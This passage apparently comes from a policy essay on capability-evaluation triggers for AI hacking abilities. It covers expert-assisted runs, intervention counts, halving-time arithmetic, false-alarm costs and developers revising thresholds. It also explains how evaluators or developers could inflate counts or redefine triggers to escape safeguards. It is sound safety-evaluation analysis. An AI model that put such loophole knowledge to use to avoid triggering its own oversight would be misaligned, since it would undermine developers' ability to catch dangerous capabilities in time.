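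| 3.6 | 5.7 | 3.8 | 1% |
| 3 | 8.0 | 5.4 | 0.08% |
| 2 | 22.6 | More than 12 | – |

A developer that used the 8-month estimate in November 2025 would have waited until its agent needed only 1.5 interventions before acting. If the help needed then halved every 3.6 months, the agent would reach the threshold in about four months. In the worst case, three of those months would pass before the next test, leaving about one month for safeguard work that takes six.

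Even slightly underestimating how fast needed help falls shortens the warning. Suppose the developer expects help to halve every 4 months and acts at 3.2 interventions, but help actually halves every 3 months. The warning shrinks from nine months to 6.75. If the developer has to wait three months for the next test, it has 3.75 months left to prepare safeguards that take six months. By the time they are ready, the agent needs only 0.4 interventions and succeeds alone about 67% of the time, instead of the planned 50%.

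In the last row, the trigger is higher than the number of steps in the attack. If each intervention corrects one step, no agent can need that many, so the developer has to start on safeguards immediately or find a way to build them faster.

A buffer measured in effective compute has the same weakness. In Anthropic's current policy, one example has effective compute growing ninefold in a year, or 81-fold if the pace doubles. A sixfold buffer would last about ten months at the first pace and five at the second.

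The developer should therefore choose a halving time near the fast end of the plausible range and recalculate the trigger after every test. The next two models after AISI's February estimate exceeded its trend, even though leaving out any single model would have kept that estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

A constant rate also makes no allowance for jumps. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend in exploiting flaws, and a developer could add those seven months to the nine already in the rule. With a halving time of 4.7 months, this would raise the trigger from 2.5 interventions to 7.1. One jump is a poor guide to the size of the next, but a developer that adds no allowance is assuming that no jump will happen.

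A jump may also come from a new version of an existing model. In AISI's tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed a range that the earlier version hadn't. A developer that tests only at each named release could miss such a change, so it should also test substantially improved versions.

AISI's time horizons are also limited by its supply of long tasks, since only six take a person eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. AISI kept this low cap so that it could compare models over time, but the newest ones had almost reached the top of the scale. Needed help has a similar limit because it cannot fall below zero, so the evaluator should start each new series on harder tasks while older models can still be run on both the old and new tasks.

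### False alarms and their costs

An early trigger will sometimes fire when unaided success is still far off. Suppose again that an agent completes one of the twelve steps only 1% of the time. By the time it completes each of the other eleven 80% of the time, its average has fallen to 3.2 interventions per run. But it still succeeds alone in fewer than one run in a thousand, and it may stay near that level for several releases. The developer would have acted on time according to the rule, but might spend months or years with safeguards that its models didn't yet need.

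Astra's safeguards can burden both OpenAI and its customers. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored, and said the new security work had brought great cost and delays to its research. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that safeguards could mistakenly slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

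Whether to risk a false alarm depends on how much harm early safeguards might prevent. If crossing the threshold without safeguards would do 50 times as much harm as adding them early, early action is worthwhile whenever the chance of such a crossing is above 2%. The ratio could be much higher for a catastrophe, and close to one for a minor hacking ability that attackers can already get elsewhere.

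Developers can reduce the cost by matching their response to the evidence. METR thought the right response to its own conservative trigger would often be to pause and build better tests, rather than immediately pay for expensive safeguards. In the example with one hard step, the developer could keep testing that step and start on the safeguards that take longest. If the step then goes from almost impossible to easy in one release, the developer will have only the lead time gained from this early preparation.

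### Scarce experts and triggers that move

Assisted runs need people who could carry out the dangerous task themselves. Suppose an evaluator wants ten runs of each of four models on each of five attacks, and each run takes two hours of an expert's time. That is 400 hours, or ten working weeks for one person, each time the evaluator runs the series. Long attacks could take much more time.

METR wanted its protocol to be feasible for a small team in about a month, on a budget of a few million dollars. Assisted runs may not fit that schedule even with enough money, because few people have the necessary expertise and defenders need many of them too. Letting the agent retry before each intervention would save some of the experts' time, as would using fixed hints.

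A harder problem is that an assisted run relies on one expert's decisions about when and how to help. METR's protocol aimed for tests that a developer could specify in advance, that an outsider could check, and that relied as little as possible on a small group's judgement. METR also noted that evaluators who work interactively with a model can tailor the test to that model's strengths and weaknesses, which makes it difficult to create general tests ahead of time.

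A developer that wants to avoid setting off its own trigger benefits from a high count of interventions. An expert can raise the count without falsifying anything, by stepping in sooner or by dividing one correction into three. An outside evaluator should therefore set the rules for help before the run, and the expert shouldn't know where the trigger is. Recordings would let another expert check whether each intervention was necessary.

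The developer can also change the trigger after a model crosses it. METR warned that companies might face intense pressure to design replacement tests that give the desired result. Google's framework allows Google to update an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if Google judges that the risks remain acceptable and the model is still far from the capability threshold. Updating the threshold is reasonable when it was too cautious, but the company making that decision would also have to pay for the safeguards.

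Anthropic's record shows how hard it can be to judge such changes from outside. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed its first threshold for automated research, but said that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It published the rewritten policy two weeks later and revised the definition of the threshold for automated research in April and July.

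The rewrite also changed what a threshold requires. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had originally committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The new policy separates the company's own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic won't commit to following alone. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while less careful competitors continued, the world could become less safe.

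The July revision addressed a real ambiguity. Anthropic decided that a steady or slowing pace of AI progress wouldn't count as crossing the threshold, even if the pace would have been far slower without AI. The company wanted the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, which it said had proven difficult to define. The same revision could come from a sincere attempt to improve the definition or from an attempt to avoid triggering the threshold, and outsiders can't tell which from the dates alone.

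A trigger based on needed help would need protection against both. The developer could publish results under the old and new rules for at least one model and have outside experts approve any change. It could also apply the new rule only to later models, so that redefining a trigger never cancels the response to a model that has already crossed it.

### Cheaper triggers

Measuring expert help is worthwhile only if it gives an earlier or more reliable warning than tests without an expert. In the twelve-step attack, unaided tests can also give early warning. If the developer acts after any success in ten unaided runs, there is a 50% chance of triggering action when the agent needs about 2.4 interventions. If the help needed halves every four months, this point comes 7.4 months before the threshold. With 30 unaided runs, the chance reaches 50% at 3.2 interventions, the same point as the rule.

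An even chance isn't enough for safety, though. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one success at that point, the evaluator needs about 123 unaided runs. AISI allows 100 million tokens for a run on its simulated network, so this would take up to 12 billion tokens. A trigger at 5.4 interventions would require about 3,800 unaided runs. Ten assisted runs are enough to estimate the average number of interventions reasonably well in either case, so expert help becomes more useful as the buffer grows.

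The evaluator can also measure partial progress without an expert by counting the steps an unaided agent completes before its first failure. An agent at the 3.2-intervention trigger averages 2.7 of the twelve steps, and an agent at the threshold averages 8.4. This count could serve as a trigger when every step is equally hard. But if the agent usually gets stuck at step three, the count stays near two however much the agent improves at the later steps.

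A trigger that fires after any assisted success is too loose, because almost any agent can finish with enough expert help. The developer has to limit the help. One option is to act if the agent completes any of ten assisted runs with at most three interventions. In the twelve-step attack, this trigger has a 50% chance of firing when the agent averages six interventions per run and succeeds alone 0.02% of the time. If the help needed halves every four months, the agent reaches that point 12.6 months before the threshold, compared with nine months for the rule.

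This limited trigger is easy to explain and doesn't require an accurate average, but it is more likely to cause a false alarm because one lucky run is enough to set it off. A developer could reasonably use it to decide when to begin preparing safeguards, and use the average to decide when to complete them.

For most hacking tests, I expect the cheapest useful approach is to start by running every substantially improved model without help and measuring its partial progress. Testers can then give fixed hints to see whether a missing piece of information explains the failures. Expert help is most valuable on long tasks where agents repeatedly get stuck, because it reveals abilities that unaided runs never get far enough to show.

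### What an inability argument can claim

Assisted runs can strengthen an argument that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If an agent averages 3.2 interventions in the twelve-step attack, and failures at different steps are independent, it succeeds alone at most about 2.4% of the time. If three of ten assisted runs needed no help, the failures aren't independent and the 2.4% estimate is too low.

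An agent with a 2.4% success rate has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 29 independent runs, so that rate does not show inability when an attacker can try many times. Anyone arguing that the agent is unable to do the task therefore has to state how many attempts the argument covers and whether the agent can keep its progress between them.

Failure with expert help is stronger evidence than failure without it, if the expert can do the task and the agent has no other way to complete it. Even then, the result applies only to the model with the tools and elicitation used in the test. OpenAI treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on ability, which is appropriate here because someone may find a better program the following week.

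The argument should also have an expiry date. A developer that finds its model needs 6 interventions, expects that number to halve every 4 months and has a threshold of 0.67 can estimate that models will reach the threshold in about 12.6 months. If safeguards take 6 months to build, the developer must start within roughly 6.5 months, less any allowance for error. If the halving time is 3 months, it must start within about 3.5. A developer that relies on the longer estimate in its safety case should specify what result at the next test would show the estimate to be wrong.

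Such an argument covers only attacks the agent completes without help. If the assisted runs show that a skilled attacker working with the agent can already finish the attack, the developer needs safeguards now, however large the buffer is.
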